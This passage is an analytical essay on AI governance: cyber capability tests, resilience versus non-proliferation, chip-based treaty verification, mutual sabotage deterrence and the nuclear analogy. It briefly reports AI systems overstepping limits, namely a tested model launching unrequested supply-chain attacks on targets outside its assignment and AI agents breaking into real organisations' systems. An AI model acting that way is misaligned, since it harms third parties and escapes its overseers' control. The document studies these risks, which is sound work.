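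He expected the objection that computer viruses do not kill people, and thought it strengthened his case. Because the viruses are rarely deadly, more people are willing to write them and defenders can be relaxed. If a replicator threatened lives on a large scale, fewer people would release it and the response would be far more intense.

Joy compared the proposed shields to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to intercept Soviet missiles. He quoted the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who thought local defences might let through only a few percent of the missiles but called the idea of a national umbrella nonsense. If 3% of 10,000 warheads got through, 300 would explode. Drexler had proposed a shield of nanomachines that would hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy replied that nothing could prevent such a shield from attacking the biosphere, as a faulty immune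 system attacks the body. He thought shields against engineered organisms and robots would have similar problems.

Software has since failed in that way. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The program could do so much damage because it had deep access to the machines it protected. Jacobstein accepts that an artificial immune system could attack what it defends, but answers that natural ones do too and are still worth having. That is fair, though it assumes that whatever is being defended survives the attack, as most of the crashed computers did. They were working again within days.

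Software is defensible for several reasons that have little to do with how clever the defenders are. A programmer can often repair a flaw within days and send the repair to millions of machines overnight. Two months before the WannaCry attack, Microsoft published a repair for the flaw that the attack used, but most of the victims had not installed it. Failures are also usually tolerable. A company may lose a day's work, but it can disconnect the infected computer and learn how the attacker got in.

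Finally, a company can restore its systems from a copy. In June 2017 the NotPetya attack disabled the shipping company Maersk, wiping almost every copy of the records that controlled access to its network. One copy survived in Ghana, on a computer that a power cut had taken offline before the attack. Maersk used that copy to rebuild its network, and reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in about ten days.

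Human biology lacks the last two advantages. A dead person cannot be restored from a backup, and a million deaths are not an acceptable way to learn an attacker's methods. Farmers are better off because seed banks keep spare seeds for many crops. Fast repair is partly possible. Scientists designed the first Covid-19 vaccines within days or weeks of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but testing took most of the year, and billions of people then had to be vaccinated individually.

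Covid-19 also partly tests Kurzweil's prediction. He was right that people would try much harder against a deadly replicator. Governments closed much of the world economy, and vaccines arrived faster than ever before. Yet the World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic had caused about 15 million deaths by the end of 2021. A virus can spread through much of the population before even an exceptional effort takes effect. Joy, however, was too sweeping. Clean air and vaccines do not create a danger comparable to an engineered plague, although research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to prepare for them might.

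### AI in attack and defence

The defences that contained computer viruses faced human attackers, who are few and need rest. AI could supply many more attackers, or make each one more skilled. The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 report found that leading models completed about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model that could finish tasks usually requiring more than ten years of experience. The length of the tasks that models could complete alone, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling roughly every eight months. By May 2026, when the institute published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, progress was ahead of the earlier trend.

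Such tests can overstate the danger, because the targets may be easier to attack than a well-defended company and have nobody watching for intruders. They can also understate it if the testers do not bring out a model's full abilities. The institute later tested models' behaviour as well as their abilities. The Next Web (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, reported on an early version of GPT-6 Astra with some of its safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, it carried out an unrequested attack through a software supplier, against targets outside its assignment. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%. During 2026, AI agents also reached real organisations' systems without permission.

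AI helps defenders in much the same way. In August 2025 the Pentagon's research agency finished a two-year contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven teams' automated systems searched widely used software for flaws that the organisers had planted. The systems found 54 of them and repaired 43, in about 45 minutes on average. The planted flaws may not have been typical, but the systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted.

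Defenders can search their own code for flaws before they release it, which gives them a lasting advantage. If the number of serious flaws in a program is limited and AI can find nearly all of them cheaply, attackers may eventually have little left to use. The transition is more dangerous because a repair protects a machine only once it is installed, and that can take a long time, as the WannaCry victims show. An attacker can also use AI to study a newly published repair, work out which flaw it fixes, and attack machines that do not have it yet. Hospital equipment and factory controllers are especially exposed, because some of them run for decades and their owners can rarely switch them off for an update.

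So faster AI weakens the first of software's advantages, that defenders have time to install a patch. It has less effect on their ability to restore a system from a backup, provided the attacker cannot reach the backup too. But an attack on a power grid or a water supply may kill people before anyone can restore the system, and in that respect it is more like an attack on the human body than one on an office network.

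### Resilience or non-proliferation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think defence of this kind should be the main policy for AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue for resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it. They argue against non-proliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in the hands of a few.

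They doubt that non-proliferation can be enforced for long, because the knowledge needed to build models is widespread and the cost keeps falling. They also think non-proliferation would make society more fragile. If everyone relied on two or three approved models, a single flaw could affect them all, and fewer outsiders would be able to study the technology or build defences with it. Companies would face less competition, and power would be concentrated.

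They also argue for placing defences at the points where someone could misuse a model's output. A model asked to write a persuasive email often lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, because the harm lies in what the user does with the email. A mail filter or a bank has more information and can stop the fraud, even if the attacker used an unrestricted model or no AI at all.

This reasoning is persuasive for fraud and most cyberattacks. It rests partly on Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI will transform the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, and that this leaves time to adapt. But an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt it, and may have a new capability as soon as a developer publishes a model's weights.

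The more basic reply is that resilience helps only if society can survive the failure. Brown and Duguid assumed the same when they trusted society to correct its course. If one release of an engineered virus could kill billions, as in Bostrom's example of the five-person team, preparing to recover would be a poor substitute for preventing the release. The same would be true of an AI system that escaped human control and could not be stopped.

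Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of such catastrophes, so it is a weak basis for drastic restrictions that have known drawbacks and might increase other risks. But this uncertainty does not make the probability small, and their own forecast of slow change is uncertain too.

Considering each danger separately removes part of the disagreement. Resilience against a virus includes clean air and stocks of protective equipment, and it is compatible with limits on who may buy dangerous DNA. A DNA supplier that screens orders is practising non-proliferation at one of the later points where Narayanan and Kapoor want defences. For loss of control over AI, there is no known equivalent of that supplier outside the AI industry, because the dangerous system and the one people want to use may be the same model. Limits on that model, or on how developers train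 it, are harder to replace with defences elsewhere.

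## Checking that a technology has been given up

A limit on how companies train AI, like a limit on a weapon, reassures rivals only if they can check that everyone is keeping to it. Joy expected checking to be hard but possible, with the difficulty "directly proportional to the difficulty of distinguishing relinquished from legitimate activities". He thought inspectors would have to work in cyberspace as well as in buildings, and that companies would need new ways to protect their trade secrets. His model was the checks on biological weapons, although the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors and still has none.

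Joy's rule covers only part of the problem. Even though a secret bomb factory has no legitimate use, inspectors still have to find it in time for someone to act.

### Where checking fails

Checking takes five steps, and a weakness in any one of them can undermine the rest. The parties declare what they have, inspectors look for anything undeclared, they monitor the declared sites, they recognise a breach when one occurs, and other governments respond before the violator has gained much.

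| Step | Nuclear material | Pathogens | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare | Operators can weigh it and keep accounts | A declared quantity means little, because cultures grow | Owners can count their chips |
| Locate | Hard for small secret plants | Very hard, since a vial fits in a pocket | Easy for the largest data centres, very hard for a few dozen chips |
| Monitor | Good, with cameras, seals and visits | Poor, because vaccine work looks similar | Promising but unproven |
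| Recognise a breach | Usually possible at declared sites | Often only after an outbreak or a defection | Possible for large training runs, doubtful for small experiments |
| Respond in time | Depends on political will | May be too late once an agent spreads | Perhaps months, and fewer as chips accumulate |

Nuclear material is the easiest to check because it is scarce and radioactive and does not multiply. Even so, inspectors missed Iraq's secret enrichment work in the 1980s because they visited only sites that Iraq had declared. In North Korea, samples that inspectors took in 1992 did not match the government's account of how much plutonium it had made. The inspectors asked to see two more sites, and North Korea refused. A deal froze the country's plutonium production from 1994 to 2002, but North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

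Pathogens make every step of checking difficult. A laboratory can regrow its stock from one vial, and inspectors would have to judge what the staff intend to do with the pathogen, which is also the difficulty with Joy's rule.

AI training falls between the two. It takes scarce and expensive machines, but from outside, a data centre running a permitted service looks much like one training a forbidden model.

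### A treaty built around chips

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people know how to build it safely. They and Barnett work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. Someone who thinks this unlikely may find that the treaty requires far too much sacrifice, but its account of what inspectors could see is useful either way.

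The treaty measures training in floating-point operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. It forbids training runs that use more than 10^24 of them. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of late 2024, used about three times that many. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission, and people could keep using existing models.

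Governments would have 120 days to bring every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into declared data centres, so that inspectors know which machines to monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the ceiling. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre.

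Inspectors inside the data centres could measure power use and network traffic, and rerun declared work to see whether the results match. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could prevent training while still letting finished models run. Some of these methods have precedents at nuclear sites, where the IAEA already has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre as highly feasible within two years, and cites the START nuclear treaty as a model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking building designs, as the IAEA does, so that nobody can add a hidden room full of chips.

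How hard it is to find an undeclared data centre depends on its size. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000 H100 chips, since it has a large footprint, gives off heat and needs a substantial power supply. They are unsure about one with 1,000 chips and expect one with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They also think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. If one owner gathered 100,000 of these in one place, the chips could reach the treaty's ceiling in under three hours, though a site that large would be hard to hide.

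A ceiling largely avoids the difficulty in Joy's rule, because inspectors do not have to judge what a developer intends. Any run above the ceiling is a breach unless the treaty's technical body has exempted it. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants took the same approach when they proposed forbidding every national enrichment plant.

The treaty's limits on research raise the same difficulty. The treaty restricts work that would make general-purpose models much more capable or cheaper to train, but permits work on particular uses such as medical diagnosis. A better training method could help with both. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the proposal, Scher (2025) acknowledged that it is hard to tell benign AI from dangerous AI.

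Researchers can also work on a small scale. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that about half of the innovations used in two well-known models took fewer than eight H100s to develop. Scher calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable". However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so confirming a result would often take more chips and be easier to notice.

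Under the draft treaty, a government that suspects a hidden site can request a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours. But the executive council must approve the request unanimously, and its first members are the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of itself. This is a serious flaw, and the Biological Weapons Convention has much the same one. The draft also protects each side's satellites and other intelligence gathering, which would help. Refusing an inspection would look suspicious, but it would not show what was inside the site.

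### How governments could lose the option

Barnett asks what could make such a regime unworkable before governments decide they want it. He identifies fifteen ways this could happen, sorts them into four groups, and rates how easily governments could reverse each.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new ones | Owners defeat the monitoring |
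| Training limits | Methods become more efficient; new kinds of AI need less training | Developers train across scattered small clusters; limits on research fail | |
| Dangerous models | Somebody trains one, releases one, or releases one that can run without people | | |
| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; relations between powers change | AI companies block restraint; states refuse inspection; nobody enforces the rules |

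The first column contains only methods and models, which people can copy. Governments can change a policy or, with more difficulty, track down chips, but they cannot make everyone forget an efficient training method. The pathways also make one another worse. For example, a more efficient method is more dangerous if thousands of chips have gone missing, because more people can use it without being detected.

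Barnett wants governments to act before anyone trains a "catastrophically dangerous" model, which includes one that could help to build a more dangerous successor or that somebody could modify to do harm. Restricting training is easier than restricting use because training takes thousands of times as many chips as running the finished model. Once a dangerous model existed, inspectors would have to monitor small clusters of chips as well. They would also have to either recognise weapons work or AI research among ordinary requests, or allow chips to run only approved models.

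A developer that deleted its model could not prove that no copy remained. Training normally spreads the weights across many chips, and developers save more copies as they go. Someone, most easily the developer, could have taken a copy before inspectors arrived. Even tamper-proof records might miss this, since a spy can sometimes reconstruct data from a chip's physical signals, such as its power use. Inspectors could check South Africa's disarmament against the uranium it had kept, but they could not detect a copied model this way, because copying a file leaves the original intact.

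Barnett doubts that anyone would recognise a point of no return in advance, so he wants governments to prepare now. They could require new chips to report their location or stop working, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips. They could also use export controls to keep chipmaking in a few countries. None of this would halt AI development, and Barnett considers the drawbacks minor. That seems right for location reporting, but pushing small buyers towards renting would make them depend on a few large companies.

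### How a fixed ceiling erodes

Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, the slowest rate Barnett cites. After three years, the same ability takes 1/27 as much computing. A model within the ceiling of 10^24 operations could then have abilities that once took 2.7 × 10^25. To keep out the same abilities, governments would have to lower the ceiling to about 3.7 × 10^22.

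Small clusters cause a worse problem. Sixteen unmonitored H100s would originally have needed two years to train a model at the ceiling. Three years later, they could train an equally capable one in 27 days. To prevent this, inspectors would have to monitor every cluster with more than 0.6 of an H100's computing power.

This is why the treaty restricts research as well as chips. Scher guesses that a ban would cut the effort spent on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, even the higher figure would stretch those three years to thirty. He calls the guess speculative, and a few talented people might make a disproportionate share of the progress. An advance in distributed training could also defeat the regime, even if training still needed as much compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that checks on AI chips would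 fail if a network of thousands of home electronic devices could do the same work. The "Compute Pause Button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have the same weakness because it also relies on thresholds and hardware controls.

### Time to respond

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreed between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. At first, the follower gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, so it would need 12 months, not six, to catch up with a leader that had stopped. If the follower cheats, the leader has at most 12 months to notice and respond.

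But computing power in the model doubles every six months even during the pause. Two years into the pause, a follower that cheated could catch up in 5.7 months. The faster a cheater could catch up, the more closely the countries must monitor each other to deter cheating, and closer monitoring costs more. With Gan's figures, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

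The figures describe an invented scenario, so these dates are not forecasts. It is still plausible that cheating would get faster every year if countries stopped training but kept adding chips. The MIRI treaty allows its council to limit chip production, which would slow that acceleration.

Gan counts the resources needed for monitoring but not the military risk a country takes by letting a rival inspect its facilities. He cites Coe and Vaynman, who argued in 2020 that arms control is rare partly because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Opening military data centres to inspection carries this risk, but a government that hides them will arouse suspicion even if it is complying.

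Critics also disagree about whether the MIRI treaty is too strict or too weak. Some would destroy the chips, because a country that still had them could leave the treaty and quickly resume banned AI development, while rebuilding the supply would take perhaps a decade. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter warning time so that existing AI services can keep running.

Another objection is that countries outside the treaty could carry on. MIRI replies that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could deter and detect them. This reply is convincing for small countries that have to import their chips, but weak if China stays out. The treaty allows sabotage and military attacks on data centres as a last resort, but a threat to bomb one in a nuclear-armed country would be hard to believe and extremely dangerous to carry out.

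### The price in privacy and liberty

If a dangerous technology needs no scarce equipment, inspectors have little to watch except people. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom considered preventive policing that could stop almost every attempt by individuals to use "easy nukes", and much stronger global governance to counter dangerous rivalry between states. He illustrated the policing with a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings, and officers intervene when it flags something suspicious. He said a sufficiently vulnerable world might need this, but he did not propose adopting it at once, and he acknowledged that governments could abuse it.

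One objection is that even very accurate software would make many mistakes. If it had a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly flagging any given person each day, officers monitoring eight billion people would receive about 8,000 false alarms daily. Biologists doing legitimate work with viruses would probably set off more than their share. A more serious objection is that a government able to stop every plot could also suppress all protest, and a tyranny that nobody could organise against might last indefinitely. The officials in charge might also exempt their own weapons programmes.

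Bostrom can reply that all this would still be better than the end of civilisation. That is true if the world is as vulnerable as he fears, but he argues only that people should not confidently rule that out. Building the system early would mean accepting a definite danger of tyranny to guard against a catastrophe that may never arise.

Counting chips is much less intrusive, because few individuals own half a million dollars' worth of AI hardware and inspectors can count machines without monitoring people's private lives. Checking what the machines are running may expose customers' data, though, so the treaty would restrict what inspectors could see and remove. Scher and colleagues respond to the charge that the treaty would enable authoritarian rule by arguing that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave between one and ten people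 in control of it. This argument is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely fairly soon, and the inspectors' own powers could still do harm.

The research limits are more intrusive. Scher and colleagues list 28 ways to support them, including interviews, monitoring software on work computers, search warrants, sting operations and even lie detectors, which scientists have not found reliable. These would mostly affect thousands or tens of thousands of specialists, far fewer people than Bostrom's tags would. But if training came to need so little computing power that home computers could do it, a regime that began with chips would have to monitor homes as well. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is feasible and consider it morally undesirable.

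### Oaths and whistleblowers

Joy's proposed oath, which he compared to the Hippocratic oath, would need people willing to report violations "even at high personal cost". It would not bind people who refused to take it, and a determined cheat could swear it falsely. It would be more useful in a project that needs many people, because one person with a conscience could expose the rest.

The many-actors formula implies that larger secret projects are more likely to be exposed, which helps inspectors. If each member of a project independently has a 1% chance per year of reporting it, the yearly chance of exposure is 10% for a project of ten people, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. Real chances may be much lower, because organisers pick loyal staff and punish informers. Even the huge Soviet biological weapons programme ran for more than fifteen years after its expansion before Pasechnik defected.

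Governments can therefore protect and pay whistleblowers rather than rely only on their courage. The draft treaty would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families and cancel any contract that forbids them to speak. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives them no such protection. Scher also suggests paying whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives people who report financial wrongdoing 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

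Automation would weaken this safeguard. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect. If a secret project then needed ten people instead of 500, the yearly chance of exposure in the example would fall from 99% to 10%.

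## How far artificial intelligence resembles weapons of mass destruction

Most proposals for checking AI borrow from nuclear inspection, which makes sense only if AI is like nuclear weapons in the respects that make inspection work. But people who compare the two often mean different things, and one of their claims could be true while the others are false. Some mean that AI could kill as many people, others that similar institutions could control it, and a few that people should give it up for similar reasons.

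### What researchers take from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) surveys academic work on this comparison. Sophia Hatz, who works on peace and conflict at Uppsala University, searched two scholarly databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that paired "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", then followed up their reference lists. She kept 43 works that were mainly about AI, drew explicitly on the nuclear domain and made recommendations. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, and those that only wanted to extend existing law to particular uses of AI.

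She sorts them into four problem areas. The first is the early development of a powerful technology. Toby Ord, for example, concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that AI developers cannot leave safety work until the end and rely on secrecy to buy time for it. The second is international security. In one model of a technology race, investing in safety can increase the risk because it encourages states to deploy immature systems sooner. The third is international institutions, and many of these works discuss an AI version of the IAEA. The fourth is safety regulation within a country, where the usual precedents are the agencies that license nuclear power stations and aircraft.

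Hatz's main finding is that the analogy can be useful even if the technologies are not closely similar. It provides concepts, such as deterrence, and warnings. For example, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND concluded from the Baruch Plan that rivals will not think a proposal fair if it locks in one country's lead. The analogy also makes drastic policies easier to discuss, because serious people once proposed handing the atomic bomb to an international body.

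Hatz's review cannot show how good the analogy is, because she selected works that use it. Someone who studied nuclear history and found nothing relevant to AI would probably not have written a paper that met her criteria. She also counts it as useful to discover that a nuclear policy would fail for AI, so the analogy gets credit whether or not the comparison holds. Making a policy easier to discuss is a benefit only if the policy is good, and nuclear history also made it respectable to propose a "Manhattan Project-style" effort to build AI with superhuman abilities. Fortune (2025) reported that a US congressional commission had proposed such an effort, and that the energy secretary had also compared the country's AI effort to the Manhattan Project.

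### The critics' objections

The most common objection to the comparison is that AI is not a weapon. A nuclear warhead has one use, while AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy. Divyansh Kaushik raised this objection in 2023, and Klyman and Piliero (2024) develop it furthest in *AI and the A-bomb*. They argue that a country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium from spent fuel, so inspectors can watch for those two activities. AI has no similar boundary between peaceful and harmful uses. A system that helps chemists design drugs could help a terrorist make a nerve toxin, and one that writes mass emails for a business could write disinformation.

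Klyman and Piliero distinguish peaceful from military nuclear technology too sharply. They write that separating plutonium has no peaceful purpose, but France does it commercially to make reactor fuel. Still, nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, and nobody has an equivalent measurement for a model's intended use. The objection that AI's peaceful and harmful uses are hard to tell apart defeats the claim that AI is a kind of weapon, and counts against copying the Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain over peaceful uses. It is also a strong argument against relinquishing AI as a whole, because people would lose the peaceful uses too. It is a much weaker argument against giving up one dangerous capability, provided that developers can separate that capability from the rest.

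AI is also digital, so it is hard to detect. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, contrasts it with the IAEA's safeguards, which give confidence that nobody has diverted declared material to weapons. According to Digital Watch's summary of his article, *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, he considers AI too intangible to safeguard in this way. Afina and Lewis (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*. Klyman and Piliero add that intelligence agencies can notice reactors, centrifuges and scientists crossing a border, whereas little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it.

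The difficulty of detecting AI is an objection to copying nuclear institutions, but it doesn't make AI less dangerous. The objection applies much more to finished models than to the chips that train them, and Klyman and Piliero accept that governments can control chips. Hatz cites an analysis by Mauricio Baker, who thinks checks focused on chips could reduce the problem to a level that nuclear arms control has already handled. Another work she reviews is more cautious, because chips give off no radiation and stolen model weights have no nuclear parallel. The objection mostly concerns when to relinquish AI, and it strengthens Barnett's case for acting before anyone trains a dangerous model.

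Private companies lead AI development, whereas states built the atomic bomb. Klyman and Piliero report that firms produced 51 notable models in 2023 and governments produced two. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), an account of an expert roundtable, also notes this difference. Observer Research Foundation's *The Manhattan Project for AI is a bad idea* warns that a government programme modelled on the wartime project would bring nuclear-style secrecy into a field that no government controls.

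Because private companies lead AI development, an agreement that covers only what governments build would not be enough. But governments already license privately owned nuclear reactors, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space. AI is also more concentrated than a count of 51 models suggests. Klyman and Piliero also estimate that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. This objection hardly affects the comparison of dangers, and it matters for relinquishment mainly because commercial pressures make companies reluctant to stop.

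The critics also point out that people disagree about AI's risks. After Hiroshima, nobody had to argue about what an atomic bomb could do. Stewart wrote that nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world, and that states need a shared view of a threat before they will act together. ITIF's *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism* (2023) called many of the risks "vague and speculative", unlike those of viruses and atomic bombs. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think the superpowers could agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty only once each was vulnerable to the other and both wanted fewer nuclear states. They see no comparable understanding about AI.

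If AI cannot cause harm on the scale of WMD, the comparison between them fails, so this is the most damaging objection. It also weakens the case for relinquishing AI, which would have definite drawbacks. The critics who wrote in 2023 were writing before AI agents had broken into real companies' systems. These break-ins make some of the risks less speculative, but they do not establish that AI could kill millions of people.

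Defenders reply that the bomb was once speculative too. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed harnessing atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, and that Szilard read his remarks the next day and thought of the chain reaction. This shows that an eminent sceptic can be wrong, but people who raise alarms are often wrong too, as Joy was about assemblers. One well-chosen example does not establish whether AI's critics are right.

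*Today’s AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, argues that the comparison implies the wrong kind of harm. A nuclear attack does its worst damage in minutes, and treating AI as a similar all-or-nothing threat could revive the thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. The title suggests a better comparison is nuclear winter, the slow cooling and crop failure that might follow a nuclear war. If the harm from AI does build up slowly, society has more opportunity to correct its course, but less reason to act urgently at any given time.

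The last objection, which Hatz attributes to Rumtin Sepasspour, is that AI changes too fast, and in too many possible directions, for nuclear institutions to keep up. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, agrees that treaties may be too slow and wants governance to work at "software speed". Yet nuclear technology also moved quickly at first. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus in December 1938, and the United States destroyed Hiroshima less than seven years later. By 1954 it had tested a bomb a thousand times as powerful. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not open for signature until 1968. The early pace of AI is therefore no reason to reject the comparison, but it is a good reason to doubt that institutions that took decades to build would arrive in time. That pace counts both against and for relinquishment, because a ban on today's methods may soon be obsolete,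 while a government that waits may find the dangerous model already public.

### The defenders and the deterrence proposal

Makrehchi argues that artificial intelligence resembles weapons of mass destruction in its consequences, because both could do irreversible harm far beyond the country where something goes wrong. Few who defend the comparison claim that the technologies work alike. Some instead cite nuclear history as the only long record of states restraining themselves with a weapon they badly wanted. Backovsky and Bryson, in a 2023 article for the think tank CIRSD, credit international politics with decades of widely effective nuclear governance.

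In 2019 Matthijs Maas made a careful version of this case, limited to military AI. He accepted that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race and that software is hard to inspect, but he found three lessons in nuclear history. The first is that norms and institutions can slow the spread of a weapon, even one that states have strategic reasons to want. The second is that communities of experts can work towards agreements before politicians are interested. For example, American and Soviet scientists who met at the Pugwash conferences helped persuade their governments to limit missile defences in 1972. The third is that complex systems have accidents nobody foresaw, even when people are supposed to be in control. In 1980 a faulty chip made American warning computers falsely report a large Soviet missile attack.

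Most of the objections do not undermine Maas's first two lessons, which do not depend on AI being countable or having a single use. However, applying these lessons would achieve less than a ban. The experts' success in limiting missile defence lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

The same history can support different policies. The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) starts from President Eisenhower's 1953 warning to the United Nations that the Soviet Union also had the bomb, and concludes that the United States needs federal rules to secure its leadership in AI. Klyman and Piliero, who think the differences outweigh the similarities, still want the United States and China to share safety technology, as the Americans shared the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a warhead.

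Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They reject comparisons with electricity or the printing press because these leave out the danger to national security. They prefer to compare AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology together, and they take their central proposal from nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, neither superpower dared attack because the other would have destroyed it in return. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an equivalent for AI, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), which works as follows:

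1. One state tries to build superintelligence before anyone else.
2. Its rivals expect to suffer whether it succeeds or fails. If it keeps control of the AI it can dominate them, and if it loses control everyone is in danger.
3. They therefore have reason to sabotage the project, by secretly spoiling its training runs or, if that fails, by destroying its data centres.
4. Every state knows this in advance, so none of them makes the attempt.

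Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they want states to announce how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. They also want states to keep chips and model weights away from terrorists, whom MAIM does not deter.

They cite two precedents for preventive action. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, suggested attacking the Soviet Union before it built a nuclear arsenal, and in the early 1960s American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack happened, and China tested a bomb in 1964, so these cases suggest that states often let a rival go ahead. Sabotage without war has better precedents. Around 2010 the computer worm Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, which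 delayed Iran's nuclear programme but did not end it.

MAIM also requires a state to attack earlier than nuclear deterrence does. A nuclear power promises to retaliate after an attack, so it can wait until it is sure one has happened. A state relying on MAIM has to strike before its rival finishes building its AI system, perhaps on incomplete evidence, and may destroy a data centre that was training something harmless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list preventive war among the main dangers of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best people in every kind of mental work. They think such a war is more likely if a leading state cannot convince others that it will not use AGI to dominate them.

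Deterrence also needs a recognisable trigger. A missile launch provides one, but AI improves gradually. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that a state either has nuclear weapons or does not, whereas the strategic value of AI is continuous. States would therefore have to agree on a threshold or guess at each other's. Hendrycks and colleagues count the definition of these thresholds among the "wicked problems" that have no tidy technical solution.

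Finally, rivals must be able to detect the project and damage it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that the stability of the arrangement depends on both abilities, and expresses hope that states could improve them. Detection may be the harder part, because progress in AI is harder to detect than a nuclear test, as the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues. Rivals can easily find a data centre, but not a better training method. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that if developers learn to protect or scatter their projects so well that sabotage no longer works, the only threat left is a missile strike, which would make deterrence unstable.

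These replies do not refute the motive for sabotage, but they make it doubtful that the result would be stable. MAIM is also a poor substitute for relinquishment. Under MAIM, nobody decides to do without superintelligence, so restraint lasts only as long as the threats are credible. If rivals opened their data centres enough to make the threats reliable, they would already have much of what they needed for a treaty.

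### Where biology is the better comparison

A thief can make more copies of a stolen pathogen or a model's stolen weights, but not of a stolen nuclear weapon. One theft or release can therefore undo years of control, and recovering the material from one person doesn't remove copies held elsewhere.

Artificial intelligence and weapons of mass destruction also both carry a risk of accidents. A bad reactor accident can contaminate a region, but the contamination does not multiply as an escaped virus can. In 2004 the SARS virus escaped from a laboratory in Beijing through infected researchers. Health officials contained the outbreak after nine people fell ill, one of whom died. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a similar failure of containment, since the AI agents responsible were being tested at OpenAI. Anthropic's first safety policy, written in 2023, modelled its "AI Safety Levels"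 loosely on the four biosafety levels for laboratories, which set stricter precautions for more dangerous organisms.

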